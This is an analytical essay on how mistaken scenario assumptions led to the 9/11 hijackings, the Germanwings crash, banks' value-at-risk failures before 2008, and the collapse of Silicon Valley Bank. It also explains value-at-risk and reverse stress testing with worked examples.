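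Flynn defended the design on grounds of cost. A machine that detected explosives in luggage cost about $1 million, and he thought the country needed at least 1,000. He expected about $50 million a year for them, so buying the machines alone would take 20 years, and installation could triple the cost. Until then, airlines needed a way to choose which bags to scan for bombs, and CAPPS was a reasonable one. Holding a bag until its owner boards also works against a bomber who sends his suitcase and stays behind, as at Lockerbie, but not against one who is willing to die with it.

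Accounts of the attacks differ on whether nine or ten hijackers were selectees. The Commission's staff counted nine in January 2004. The final report, published that July, adds Mohamed Atta, who flew the first aircraft into the World Trade Center, for a total of ten. CAPPS had selected him that morning in Portland, Maine, when he checked in for his connecting flight to Boston. The selection was apparently random, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Notes*.

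| Flight | Hijackers | Staff count | Final count | What selection led to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 5 | 3 | 4 | Airline scanned two men's bags and held Atta's until he boarded; one man had no checked bags |
| United 175 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Nothing, as CAPPS selected nobody |
| American 77 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Airline held two men's bags until they boarded; three men had no checked bags |
| United 93 | 4 | 1 | 1 | Airline scanned one man's bag |
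| Total | 19 | 9 | 10 | All 19 boarded |

Even the figure of ten overstates the algorithm's success. A check-in agent selected two of the ten, brothers on American 77, because one had no photo identification and both seemed suspicious. Excluding them and Atta, at most seven of the 19 hijackers were selected because of their profiles.

The sources also disagree about passengers without checked bags. Garvey testified in 2003 that CAPPS did not evaluate them, and the final report's chapter on the FAA says they were not eligible for selection. But the staff listed several hijackers without checked bags as selectees, and the final report's first chapter says CAPPS selected two of the same men. The Commission did not resolve this. Whether or not CAPPS selected these men, the airline had no bags to check, so they went on to the gate.

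A closer search of selectees might have made some difference, though they would still have kept their short knives. Callers from two of the flights reported Mace or pepper spray, which passengers could not legally carry on board, and the Commission's staff thought the older procedure would have had a better chance of finding it.

### What the FAA knew about suicide hijackers

Two plots in the mid-1990s could have led officials to question the assumption. In December 1994 armed Algerian Islamists seized Air France flight 8969 at Algiers, and French commandos stormed the aircraft at Marseille. Press reports suggested that the hijackers had meant to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. Weeks later, a fire in a Manila apartment led investigators to the Bojinka plot to bomb as many as 12 US airliners at nearly the same time. Timothy Roemer, a member of the 9/11 Commission, noted that the Manila material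 also included a proposal to crash an aircraft into CIA headquarters.

Flynn had considered both cases but discounted them. The Manila plotters had gone to great lengths not to die, planning to leave their bombs on board and get off. A French police inspector told him that the Air France hijackers and their hostages had shown signs of sympathy for each other at Marseille. Garvey considered the Eiffel Tower story unconfirmed.

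He also had a reasonable practical objection. Hijackers who wanted to hit a building would have to force a pilot to fly into it, and a pilot who knew he was going to die could choose a field instead. If the target was CIA headquarters, the pilot could put the aircraft into the Potomac. This objection holds as long as the hijackers cannot fly. Flynn testified that the idea of a full member of al Qaeda who was also a pilot "did not occur to me". He regretted not having gathered more people to ask how terrorists would do it.

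Bojinka had also shown how terrorists respond to defences. For six weeks in 1995, US officials watched the plotters change their targets and methods as the FAA imposed new measures. One plotter turned back from an air cargo facility when he saw the new measures. Garvey called the disruption of the plot perhaps aviation security's greatest success. But al Qaeda's planners had time to study the domestic system. Government reports had publicised its weaknesses, and al Qaeda's agents took surveillance flights inside the United States.

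In 1998 US intelligence agencies received a report that a group of Arabs planned to fly an aircraft full of explosives into the World Trade Center. Another report described a similar plan by Osama bin Laden to attack a US airport. Manno testified that the FBI had investigated both reports and told the FAA they were not credible, without showing the FAA the files.

FAA analysts came closer to the real plot in a briefing for airlines and airports in 2000 and early 2001, which compared domestic and foreign hijackings. They thought a domestic hijacking would be harder, so a group that wanted to exchange hostages for prisoners would have reason to act elsewhere. But they wrote that a domestic flight "would probably be preferable" for hijackers who wanted to die in a spectacular explosion. They set the idea aside because they had no indication that any group was "currently thinking in that direction".

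The Commission's staff found no credible and specific intelligence at the FAA about the plot. The analysts were right that they had none, but that meant little because FAA officials themselves described their view of terrorists inside the United States as a blind spot. Manno's unit had several hundred threat files open at any one time, so it is hard to say how far anyone could have foreseen the attack. But testing the plan for crews against a hijacker who meant to die would not have required predicting the attack.

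### How passengers on United 93 changed the plan

The hijackers relied on people to behave as the Common Strategy prescribed. One of them announced from American 11, "We are returning to the airport," although he probably broadcast it to air traffic control by mistake. The Commission's staff found no reason for the crews to depart from their training when the hijackings began, since men with knives who claimed to have a bomb looked like earlier hijackers.

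Passengers began to work out what the hijackers intended well before anyone in authority warned them. At 8:59 Brian David Sweeney called his mother from United 175 and told her that the passengers were thinking of storming the cockpit. A minute later Peter Hanson told his father that he thought the hijackers meant to fly into a building. The aircraft hit the South Tower at 9:03. On American 77, Barbara Olson asked her husband what she should tell the captain to do. He told her about the two earlier crashes, but she showed no sign of expecting another.

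United 93 left Newark more than 25 minutes late, at 8:42. By 9:07 the FAA's Boston centre had asked the agency's national command centre to warn aircraft to secure their cockpits, but the Commission found no evidence that the command centre did so. Ed Ballinger, a United dispatcher, began sending warnings on his own initiative at 9:19. In a message that reached United 93 at 9:24, he warned the pilots about cockpit intruders and told them that two aircraft had hit the World Trade Center. The captain, Jason Dahl, asked Ballinger to confirm the message at 9:26, and the hijackers attacked two minutes later.

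The passengers then had about half an hour and access to telephones. At least ten of them and two crew members spoke to people on the ground, and at least five of the calls included news of the World Trade Center. One caller reported that the passengers had voted on whether to rush the hijackers. Their assault began at 9:57. Ziad Jarrah, the hijacker at the controls, rolled the aircraft from side to side and then pitched its nose up and down to throw them off balance. The Commission concluded that the hijackers thought they were seconds from losing the cockpit when they crashed the aircraft at Shanksville, Pennsylvania, about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington.

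The news from New York was enough to convince the passengers on United 93 that staying quiet would not get them home. Both information and luck set them apart from passengers on the other flights. Passengers on United 175 reached the same conclusion but had only minutes to act on it. United 93 also had four hijackers instead of five, because an immigration inspector in Florida had turned away the man who was probably meant to be the fifth.

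### Reinforced doors and Germanwings flight 9525

After the attacks, the FAA gave US airlines until April 2003 to fit cockpit doors that could withstand intruders and small-arms fire. Crews also had to learn to keep hijackers out, since a strong door is of little use if a pilot will open it to save a hostage. Airbus designed its lock to address the same problem. A flight attendant could enter an emergency code on a keypad outside if the pilots fell ill, but a pilot inside could refuse entry and disable the keypad for several minutes. This would keep out a hijacker who had forced a flight attendant to reveal the code.

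This design works only if the threat is outside the cockpit. On 24 March 2015 the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the co-pilot alone in the cockpit. The co-pilot set the autopilot to descend and did not let the captain back in. The captain tried to break the door down. The aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its final report in March 2016 that the co-pilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately while suffering from a psychiatric illness. He had hidden the illness from his employer, and none of the doctors who knew of it told the authorities. The licensing system relied on pilots to report their own illnesses between medical examinations, but the co-pilot stood to lose his licence and his income by reporting his. The crash thus involved a false assumption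 that pilots would report their illnesses, as well as one about doors. An airline's own employee who meant to die had earlier attacked PSA 1771, though from the cabin.

Nobody has found a lock that keeps out every hijacker while always admitting an honest captain, so regulators turned to who should be in the cockpit. US airlines already had a flight attendant enter whenever one of the two pilots left. Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Union's aviation safety agency recommended the same practice. In 2016 the agency let airlines decide after assessing their risks, and German airlines dropped the practice in 2017. One argument against it was that exchanging a pilot for a flight attendant keeps the door open longer, giving a hijacker in the cabin more time to get in. In 2023 the FAA adopted a rule requiring newly built airliners to have a second barrier that protects the cockpit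 while the door is open.

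## Bank risk models before the 2008 crisis

In 1989 Dennis Weatherstone, chairman of the American bank JP Morgan, asked for one daily report on what the whole firm could lose if the next day was "a relatively bad day". Bankers could attach a probability to their answer because they had a price for almost every trading day, whereas airline planners had a list of past hijackings to reason from. Haldane, the Bank of England's director for financial stability, said in his 2009 speech *Why banks failed the stress test* that the method JP Morgan developed and published by 1996 became the industry's benchmark within a decade.

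The method is value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should not exceed over a set period with a stated probability. If daily returns follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, with an average close to zero, the formula is short:

VaR = z × σ × V

V is the value of the portfolio, σ is its volatility (the standard deviation of its daily returns), and z is a factor that depends on the chosen probability and is 2.33 for 99%. A portfolio of 100 million with a daily volatility of 1% therefore has a one-day 99% VaR of 2.33 million, and the bank should expect to lose more than that on about one day in a hundred. At a volatility of 3%, the VaR is 6.99 million.

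Banks estimated the next day's volatility from a window of past days. Suppose the window is 250 trading days, about a year, and volatility was 1% throughout. Volatility then triples overnight. On the first morning the bank still reports a VaR of 2.33 million, although the chance of a larger loss that day is now more than one in five. After 20 turbulent days the estimate has reached only 2.98 million, because 230 of the 250 days in the average were calm. With a five-year window it would be 2.47 million. A longer window is more likely to include an old crisis, but it responds more slowly to a new one. Many banks stopped assuming a bell curve and estimated the loss directly from past price changes, but their estimates depended just as much on the window.

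### The 1996 Basel rules

In 1996 the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors agree on common standards, let banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they needed against trading losses. Capital here means shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The committee set the probability at 99% and the period at ten days, and required at least a year of data. A bank could multiply its one-day VaR by the square root of ten, which gives 7.4 million for the calm portfolio above. It then had to hold capital of at least three times its average VaR over the previous 60 days, or about 22 million.

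That multiplier provided a safety margin. If volatility tripled, the ten-day VaR would rise to the same 22 million, so the capital would just cover it. But the margin depended on the bank being able to exit its positions within ten days. If it needed 60 trading days at the higher volatility, its 99% VaR would be about 54 million.

The committee also required banks to check their models against results, which is called backtesting. Each day the loss exceeded the VaR counted as an exception, and the number of exceptions over 250 days set the multiplier.

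| Exceptions in 250 trading days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3 |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.40 to 3.85 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4 |

An accurate model should produce two or three exceptions a year. It still has about an 11% chance of producing five or more, which is why the yellow zone brings only a modest penalty. Backtesting was a better check than any the FAA made of its hijacking strategy, but it can reveal an error only after losses have begun. In the example where volatility triples, the bank would expect its fifth exception after five or six weeks.

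A bank that relied on VaR was therefore making several scenario assumptions:

- The near future will resemble the sample.
- The bank can sell its positions within the period at roughly the current price.
- Correlations hold, so that a loss on one asset still tends to come with a gain on another.
- Other banks do not act alike.
- The size of a loss beyond the threshold does not matter.

### UBS and the positions missing from its risk reports

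The Swiss bank UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) attributes about half of this, $21.7 billion, to the "super senior" slices of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). These CDOs were built from subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit records. Banks pooled thousands of the mortgages into securities, then pooled slices of those securities into CDOs, which they also divided into slices. The lowest slices took the first losses. The super senior slices were rated AAA, the top credit rating, and lost money only after the slices below them had lost all their value.

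Super senior slices paid so little interest that UBS had trouble selling them, so it kept them. It also bought more from other firms. These purchases made up $20.8 billion of the $50 billion it held, according to the bank's report to shareholders, which Salmon quotes in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*.

The bank's risk staff regarded these holdings as "VaR neutral". They relied on the AAA rating to measure the risk, and they reported positions net of hedges, so a holding they considered fully hedged did not appear at all. Some of the hedges covered only the first 2% to 4% of losses. UBS eventually wrote down more than 40% of the $50 billion. A simple dollar limit on the bank's CDO holdings would have needed no estimate of probability, but most of its business lines did not have such a limit.

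UBS based its VaR and stress tests on five years of "relatively positive growth", according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a Risk.net article on the bank's shareholder report. Staff had considered harsher settings but discarded them as unrealistic.

UBS's assumption that it could sell its assets failed even in the reserve it kept for raising cash in an emergency. Varma, in *UBS thought subprime was safer than Japanese Government Bonds*, quotes the bank's explanation of how the reserve came to hold American asset-backed securities. UBS had lowered its own rating of Japan in about 2002, so the unit in charge of the reserve had to reduce its Japanese holdings. It replaced them with the American securities, which both the traders and the staff who checked their work assumed could be sold within a month at an acceptable price. They could not, and the bank wrote down $1.99 billion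 on the reserve.

Some people at UBS had doubts. Its mortgage researchers gave investors a telephone presentation entitled "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", while in 2007 the trading desks were asking for higher risk limits. The researchers still did not expect AAA securities to suffer. The internal auditors, however, told a risk committee that losses could suddenly wipe out the lower slices of a CDO, so an AAA rating on a CDO did not indicate the same safety as one on a government bond. The committee asked for a deeper analysis, which arrived after the crisis had started.

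The Swiss Federal Banking Commission criticised slow computer systems and late approvals but did not think obvious errors in the control processes had caused the write-downs. UBS's staff mostly did what the system required, but the system was wrong about AAA securities. *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue* reports that UBS took its US mortgage positions out of its daily VaR in 2008. UBS called VaR an inadequate measure for holdings it could not easily sell.

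### Twenty-five standard deviations

By August 2007, a large hedge fund run by Goldman Sachs had lost 27% of its value that year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, told the *Financial Times* that Goldman had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". One commentator interpreted this as an event that should happen once in 100,000 years.

*How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) gives the expected waiting times for large losses under a normal distribution. A daily loss of two standard deviations or more comes about once in 44 trading days, and one of five or more about once in 13,932 years. The expected wait for a loss of eight is longer than the time since the Big Bang. For a loss of 25, it is 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years, so the commentator's figure was too low by a factor of about 10¹³⁰. Two such days in a row are about as likely as winning the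 UK lottery's top prize 42 times in a row.

Dowd and colleagues anticipated but underrated the objection that real losses have "fat tails", meaning that extreme moves are much more common than under the bell curve. They called it true but irrelevant, since moving the decimal point a hundred places would still leave the event impossible in practice. But under a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard fat-tailed alternative for share returns, a 25-standard-deviation daily loss comes about once in 300 years. Several in a row would still be suspicious, but a bank with many funds could meet one.

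Viniar's remark is better read as evidence against the model. Partners at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had made the same excuse in 1998, when they called the losses that destroyed it a "10 sigma" event. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, answers them with Bayes' rule in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). Suppose a banker is 99% sure that returns are normal and 1% sure that they follow a fat-tailed distribution. A 10-sigma day has a probability of 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ under the normal model and one in a million under the fat-tailed one. Once such a day occurs, the odds on the normal model fall to 99 × 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ ÷ 10⁻⁶, or less than one in a quadrillion, so anyone who still calls it a 10-sigma event is assuming a model that is almost certainly wrong.

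Haldane attributed much of the error to the sample of data. He called the years from 1998 to 2007 the "Golden Decade". Since 1857, the standard deviation of UK economic growth had been about four times as high as in those years, and that of inflation about seven times. UK regulators asked banks to simulate a one-in-25-year shock. In the 25 years before 2007, the worst year for growth was −1.4%, but over the long record a one-in-25-year shock averaged −3.8%. When Haldane's staff calculated VaRs for UK banks from their share returns and then added the crisis to the data, the VaRs rose by almost 60% on average.

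But more historical data would not have been enough without a different formula. In Haldane's table, the standard deviation of monthly UK share returns is 4.1% both for the decade to 2007 and for the record going back more than three centuries, so a normal VaR would come out almost the same for both. Kurtosis, which measures how much weight lies in rare extreme moves, was 3.8 in the calm decade and 62.3 over the long run.

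### When every bank sells at once

The French army in 1940 faced an opponent who could study its plan, but banks that used VaR could cause the bad event themselves. If the bank with the 100 million portfolio has a VaR limit of 2.33 million and volatility rises from 1% to 3%, it must cut the portfolio to about 33 million to stay within the limit. If other banks hold similar assets and use similar models, they sell as well. Prices then drop further, measured volatility rises again, and every bank's VaR goes up.

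Jón Daníelsson and six colleagues, among them Charles Goodhart and Hyun Song Shin, warned of this in *An Academic Response to Basel II* in 2001, when the Basel Committee was preparing its next set of rules. They argued that regulators were treating risk as though it came from outside the financial system, when banks' own reactions create part of it. Rules that push banks towards the same model can therefore cause crashes that would not otherwise happen. They also warned that the usual models underestimated the chance of several assets falling together, and that regulators were relying too heavily on credit rating agencies. UBS's losses six years later closely matched the warning about rating agencies.

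Forced selling probably contributed to Goldman's bad week in August 2007. In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested that one or more funds had sold large portfolios quickly and pushed down the prices of shares that similar funds also held. Funds that had nothing to do with mortgages lost heavily within days. A volatility estimate based on years without forced selling cannot include this effect.

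Haldane recalculated banks' value at risk (VaR) on the condition that other banks were in trouble at the same time. This raised the median UK bank's figure by about 40%. He also noted that in a crisis the correlations between assets move towards one, which removes the benefit of diversification when a bank most needs it.

### The fall in house prices

Mortgage losses depended on house prices, which change more slowly than daily market prices, and analysts assessed this risk better than their employers' results suggest. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making sense of the subprime crisis*, read what mortgage analysts had written before the crash. The analysts generally understood that a fall in house prices would be disastrous for the market, but they gave such a fall a low probability.

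Analysts at Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, had estimated that subprime loans would lose 11.1% if house prices stayed flat and 17.1% in a "meltdown" in which prices fell by 5% a year (passage reproduced in Econlib, 2013). They gave the meltdown a probability of 5%, so it added less than one percentage point to the expected loss (0.05 × 17.1 = 0.86) and would have had little effect on the price of a bond valued on that basis.

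For a holder of super senior CDOs, the 17.1% loss mattered much more than the 0.86. Many CDOs consisted of the thin BBB-rated slices of mortgage securities, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission puts the usual cushion beneath those slices at 9% to 12%. A 17.1% loss across the mortgages would have wiped out the cushion and most of the slices. The super senior holder had a claim only on those slices, so the AAA rating would have offered little protection, and this could be worked out without secret information.

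The 5% probability estimate is understandable, because American house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide since the Depression and the analysts had almost no cases to count. It seems odd, though, that banks prepared for the worst trading day in a hundred but treated a scenario with a one-in-twenty chance as remote. Lehman's meltdown scenario was also too mild. It assumed that prices would fall 5% a year for three years, a total of 14%, but the Case-Shiller national index fell by more than a quarter between 2006 and 2012.

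Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that bought or guaranteed a large share of American mortgages, had to hold enough capital to pass a government stress test that included a fall in house prices. A stress test calculates what a given adverse scenario would do to an institution. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), used this one from 2002. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) examined how the test handled 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and identified two problems. OFHEO never changed the model or its parameters while the stress test rule was in force, although lending changed a great deal in those years, and the scenario's fall in house prices was not severe enough.

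In the summer of 2008, OFHEO, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, still described both companies as adequately capitalised. The government took control of them that September. OFHEO had prepared for the right kind of event, but at too small a size. It was responsible for testing the companies and had plenty of mortgage data, but it did not update its model. Roland (2015), in *US stress tests of Fannie, Freddie 'spectacular failure,' Fed finds*, reports that the research director of the New York Fed drew the lesson for the tests that regulators have run on large banks since 2009.

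### How much of the damage was VaR's fault

Some banks that used VaR came through the crisis well. *Risk Mismanagement*, a January 2009 *New York Times Magazine* article by Joe Nocera, describes how Goldman's mortgage business lost money ten days in a row in December 2006. The losses were small, but they and other indicators, including VaR, worried Viniar enough to call a meeting of traders and risk managers. They decided to reduce the bank's exposure to mortgages. Viniar's remark about 25 standard deviations came eight months later and concerned a different part of the firm. In March 2008 the Senior Supervisors Group, made up of banking regulators from several countries, reported that firms that had avoided large losses tended to compare several risk measures with different assumptions and to value complex securities themselves.

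This is good evidence that a careful bank could use VaR as one signal among several, but weaker evidence that every bank could have avoided the losses. Goldman reduced its exposure partly by selling to others, and if all the large banks had tried to do so in December 2006, prices would have fallen then.

Löffler (2009) defended conventional risk modelling more broadly. In his view, banks' existing tools could produce a housing crash as a stress scenario, but either risk managers failed to apply them or their superiors overruled the results. Producing that scenario was easier for him than it would have been in 2005, because he wrote after the crash, when everyone knew that house prices were the variable to model. But Lehman's scenarios partly support his view, since its analysts did model a fall in house prices and got a useful answer.

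Because banks were highly leveraged, bad risk estimates led to insolvencies. A 5% loss on assets wipes out the capital of a bank whose assets are 20 times its capital, but only half the capital of a bank whose assets are 10 times its capital. VaR contributed to this leverage because the Basel rules set lower capital requirements when VaR was low. UBS needed very little capital for its AAA holdings and had no hard limit on its balance sheet until mid-2007. Its risk committee had considered a request for a limit that March but did not approve it.

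Bankers also had reasons not to test severe scenarios. Haldane recalled that, before the crisis, the Bank of England asked a group of banks why the scenarios in their stress tests were so mild. One banker replied that nobody had any incentive to show management a severe one, because in such a shock they would lose their bonuses and possibly their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway. The others present looked down at their shoes.

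Incentives probably did more to stop people from questioning their beliefs about house prices than to create those beliefs. The Swiss investigators found no evidence that UBS managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for a bonus, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) argue in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* that borrowers and investors mostly acted sensibly given what they believed about house prices, and that the belief was the mistake. UBS's purchases from other banks fit this explanation better than the idea that insiders knowingly sold bad securities to uninformed buyers.

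### Expected shortfall

VaR gives no information about losses beyond its threshold. A trading desk that sells insurance against a market crash might earn a small premium on most days and lose 50 million on one day in 200. Its one-day 99% VaR would show no loss, because the probability of the large loss is only 0.5%. Real firms had trades like this. Haldane calculated that a firm that sold five-year protection against a 40% fall in UK shares in June 2007 would have faced a loss of roughly 60 times its premium by early 2009.

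Expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst days, which the Basel Committee set at the worst 2.5%. On the insurance desk, one in five of those days is a crash, so the expected shortfall is about 10 million. For the ordinary portfolio of 100 million with normal returns and 1% volatility, it is 2.34 million, almost the same as the old 99% VaR of 2.33 million. Switching from VaR to expected shortfall therefore raises the figure for a bank exposed to rare, large losses but barely changes it for one with normally distributed losses.

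The committee adopted expected shortfall in 2016 and revised the standard in 2019. Banks must now calibrate expected shortfall to a period of severe stress. For assets that are hard to sell, they must also replace the ten-day period with one of up to 120 days.

Expected shortfall still depends on data and on choices within the model. A sample without any losses on AAA securities would have given UBS a low figure by either measure. The choice of method can also change the result substantially. In 2012, JP Morgan first reported the VaR of its Chief Investment Office as $67 million under a new method, then restated it as $129 million under the old one once the unit's large trading loss became clear, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*. The stress period matters as much. Regulators introduced stressed VaR as an interim measure after the crisis. When UBS added the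 Covid-19 months to the data behind its stressed VaR, its market risk-weighted assets, the total from which regulators calculate capital, rose by 11% in one quarter, mostly for that reason, according to *UBS factors in Covid shock to stressed VAR, causing RWA surge*.

Ten years after the committee's decision, banks in Canada, Japan and Switzerland work under the new rules. The European Union and the United Kingdom have postponed them to January 2027, and the UK has given banks that use their own models a further year. US regulators proposed a version in 2023, which the banks fought, and never finalized it. Supervisors still use VaR for backtesting under the new standard because it is easy to check whether a day's loss passed a threshold, while verifying an average over rare days takes years. *UBS logs three VAR breaches on legacy Credit Suisse positions* reports that after UBS took over Credit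 Suisse in 2023, it recorded three exceptions in one quarter on inherited positions, two short of the number that triggers a higher multiplier.

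## Stress tests and reverse stress tests in banking since 2009

By February 2009 investors had stopped believing what American banks reported about their losses, so the US government made its own estimates. Supervisors calculated how much each of the 19 largest banks would lose over two years if the recession was worse than forecasters expected. Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, called the exercise an ad hoc measure to restore confidence in the banks. He was at the Treasury when it began and is now a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

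Supervisors begin a stress test by writing an economic scenario, with figures for unemployment, house prices, share prices and interest rates. Models estimate the losses the bank would take on each type of loan and security in that scenario. The supervisors subtract these losses from the bank's capital, add what the bank would earn in the meantime, and check whether enough capital remains. They can include a fall in house prices even if the historical data contain none, which a VaR model could not do.

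In May 2009 the supervisors announced that ten of the 19 banks needed a total of about $75 billion more capital. The Treasury had promised to supply whatever the banks could not raise from investors, and that promise probably did as much to calm the markets as the scenario did. The scenario was not especially harsh. Under it, unemployment averaged 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010. Unemployment actually averaged 9.3% in 2009, though it stayed below the scenario's level in 2010.

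The Federal Reserve has tested large banks every year since 2011. *Statement on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (Cook, 2026) credits the tests with letting supervisors raise weaknesses with banks well before those weaknesses become dangerous. The results also cost banks money by raising their capital requirements. A bank whose capital falls from 12% to 8.5% of its risk-weighted assets in the test must hold roughly 3.5 percentage points more than the minimum, an amount called the stress capital buffer.

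The Federal Reserve's 2026 stress test covered 32 banks. In its scenario, unemployment peaks at 10%, house prices fall by about 30% and commercial property prices fall by 39% (regreport.info, *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests*, 2026). The fall in house prices is slightly larger than the one from 2006 to 2012, so a bank that passes could probably survive a repeat of the last mortgage crisis.

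### Working backwards from the loss

A supervisor can choose the wrong scenario, and a bank that writes its own has reasons to keep it mild, as bankers had admitted to the Bank of England. In May 2009 the Basel Committee told banks, in its *Principles for Sound Stress Testing Practices and Supervision*, to look for scenarios that could threaten their survival. In December the Financial Services Authority, then the main British financial regulator, required firms to work out what would make their business models fail. Both called this a reverse stress test, because the bank starts with the bad outcome and then looks for scenarios that would produce it. A bank cannot get a reassuring result by picking a mild scenario, because the scenario has to be severe enough to cause that outcome.

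Many scenarios lead to any given loss, and most of them are absurd, so the bank looks for the most plausible one. Suppose that the loss depends on a list of risk factors, x, such as changes in interest rates and house prices. The factors follow a normal distribution with an average of zero. Their covariance matrix, S, records how much each factor varies and how far they move together. A second list, c, gives the bank's loss for each unit of each factor, so the total loss is c'x, meaning each factor times its sensitivity, added up. The distance of a scenario from an ordinary day is then

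d(x) = √(x'S⁻¹x)

This counts standard deviations, adjusted for the correlations between factors, and a scenario is less plausible the greater its distance. Among all scenarios with a loss of at least L, the least distance is

d = L ÷ √(c'Sc)

and the scenario that achieves it is x = L × Sc ÷ (c'Sc). The formula has a simple reading. The total loss also follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of √(c'Sc), so d is the number of standard deviations between an ordinary day and a loss of L.

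Suppose a bank is exposed to two factors, each with a variance of 1, and loses one unit for each unit of either, so c = (1, 1). The bank wants to know how it could lose 3. If the correlation between the factors is ρ, then c'Sc is 2 + 2ρ.

| Assumed correlation | c'Sc | Most plausible scenario | Distance | Chance of losing 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | both factors rise by 1.5 | 3 | about 1 in 740 |
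| +0.5 | 3 | both factors rise by 1.5 | 1.73 | about 1 in 24 |

The bank finds the same scenario whichever correlation it assumes, but a manager who believes the correlation is negative will dismiss that scenario as very unlikely, while one who believes it is positive will expect it fairly often. In a reverse test, the bank therefore doesn't choose how severe the scenario is, but it still relies on an assumed correlation, which it usually estimates from past data. That estimate can quickly become wrong. For most of the two decades before 2022, American shares and government bonds tended to move in opposite directions, so a fund that held both had some protection. In 2022 shares lost about 18% and investment-grade bonds about 13%.

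*How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) instead defines a region of plausible scenarios around the ordinary day and searches all of it for the worst loss. For a linear loss, the worst loss within distance k is k × √(c'Sc), so this method arrives at the same scenario as the previous one. Searching the whole region also guards against a scenario writer overlooking the worst combination.

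Breuer and colleagues also showed that the most plausible way to set the factors a scenario leaves unspecified is to give each one its expected value, given the stressed factors. In the example, suppose the scenario raises the first factor by 3 and doesn't specify the second. If their correlation is +0.5, the second factor rises by 1.5 and the bank loses 4.5, but if it is −0.5, the second factor falls by 1.5 and the bank loses only 1.5.

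Real losses are rarely linear or normally distributed. In *Stress Scenario Selection by Empirical Likelihood*, Paul Glasserman, Chulmin Kang and Wanmo Kang (2015) estimate the most likely scenarios for a large loss directly from historical data, adjusting for fat tails. Their method doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it relies on past losses that resemble the future one.

### Silicon Valley Bank

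A scenario writer who starts from high unemployment will usually assume falling interest rates, because central banks cut rates in most recessions. CU Times' *Fed's bank tests overlooked risk of rapid rise in interest rates* (2023) found that, except in 2013 and 2015, nearly all the Federal Reserve's scenarios were recessions in which inflation and short-term rates fell. After inflation surged, the Federal Reserve raised rates by more than four percentage points within a year, starting in March 2022.

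Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), whose customers were mostly technology companies backed by venture capital, had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise because new bonds pay more. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling some of these bonds and needed new capital. ANI's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that deposit insurance did not cover 94% of SVB's deposits, that customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and that the bank expected withdrawals of more than $100 billion to follow. Regulators closed it on 10 March.

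A reverse stress test would have been easy to do for a bank like this. For example, a bank might have assets of 100 and capital of 8, with 55 of the assets in bonds that lose 6% of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rise. Losses on the bonds would wipe out its capital once rates had risen by 8 ÷ (55 × 0.06), or about 2.4 points, which is about how much the yield on ten-year US government bonds rose in 2022. In a recession scenario where rates fall by 2.4 points, the same bonds would gain 8, so a supervisor who tested only that scenario would see the bank's most dangerous holding as a source of strength.

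The Virginia Bankers Association pointed out that SVB still counted as well capitalised when it failed. Accounting rules let a bank value bonds that it intends to hold to maturity at roughly what it paid, so most of SVB's bond losses never reached its reported capital. Kupiec (2023) told a Senate committee that public filings were enough, without a stress test, to show that SVB was probably insolvent at market prices by early March.

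The Federal Reserve's falling-rate scenarios cannot have directly caused SVB's failure, because SVB would not have faced the full test before 2024. A 2018 law had ended annual stress tests for banks of its size. The Virginia Bankers Association doubted that the test would have caught the problem anyway. The association represents banks that wanted the lighter rules, but the record of scenarios supports its view. Testing SVB in 2022 would have helped only if the test had included a scenario with rising rates.

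Some of SVB's own tests correctly showed that it was at risk. It failed its internal liquidity stress tests, which estimate whether a bank has enough cash to survive a run. The Federal Reserve's review of April 2023, as quoted in regreport.info's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), says that the bank guarded against falling rates and removed hedges that would have paid out when rates rose. The bank also changed its risk-management assumptions so that its measured risks came out smaller. SVB was wrong to expect falling rates, and by changing its assumptions after a bad result, it also failed to act on a test that had worked.

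Many liquidity tests would also have been inadequate for a run this fast. Actual and expected withdrawals over the two days came to about four-fifths of SVB's deposits at the end of 2022. The main international liquidity rule, the liquidity coverage ratio, compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with its outflows over 30 days of stress.

Supervisors bear part of the blame, though official accounts disagree about why they were slow. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed "a textbook case of mismanagement" and its own supervisors' failure to act forcefully enough. According to Kitco (2023), staff also told the reviewers that the 2018 law had changed the culture of supervision, and that supervisors were under pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to produce more proof.

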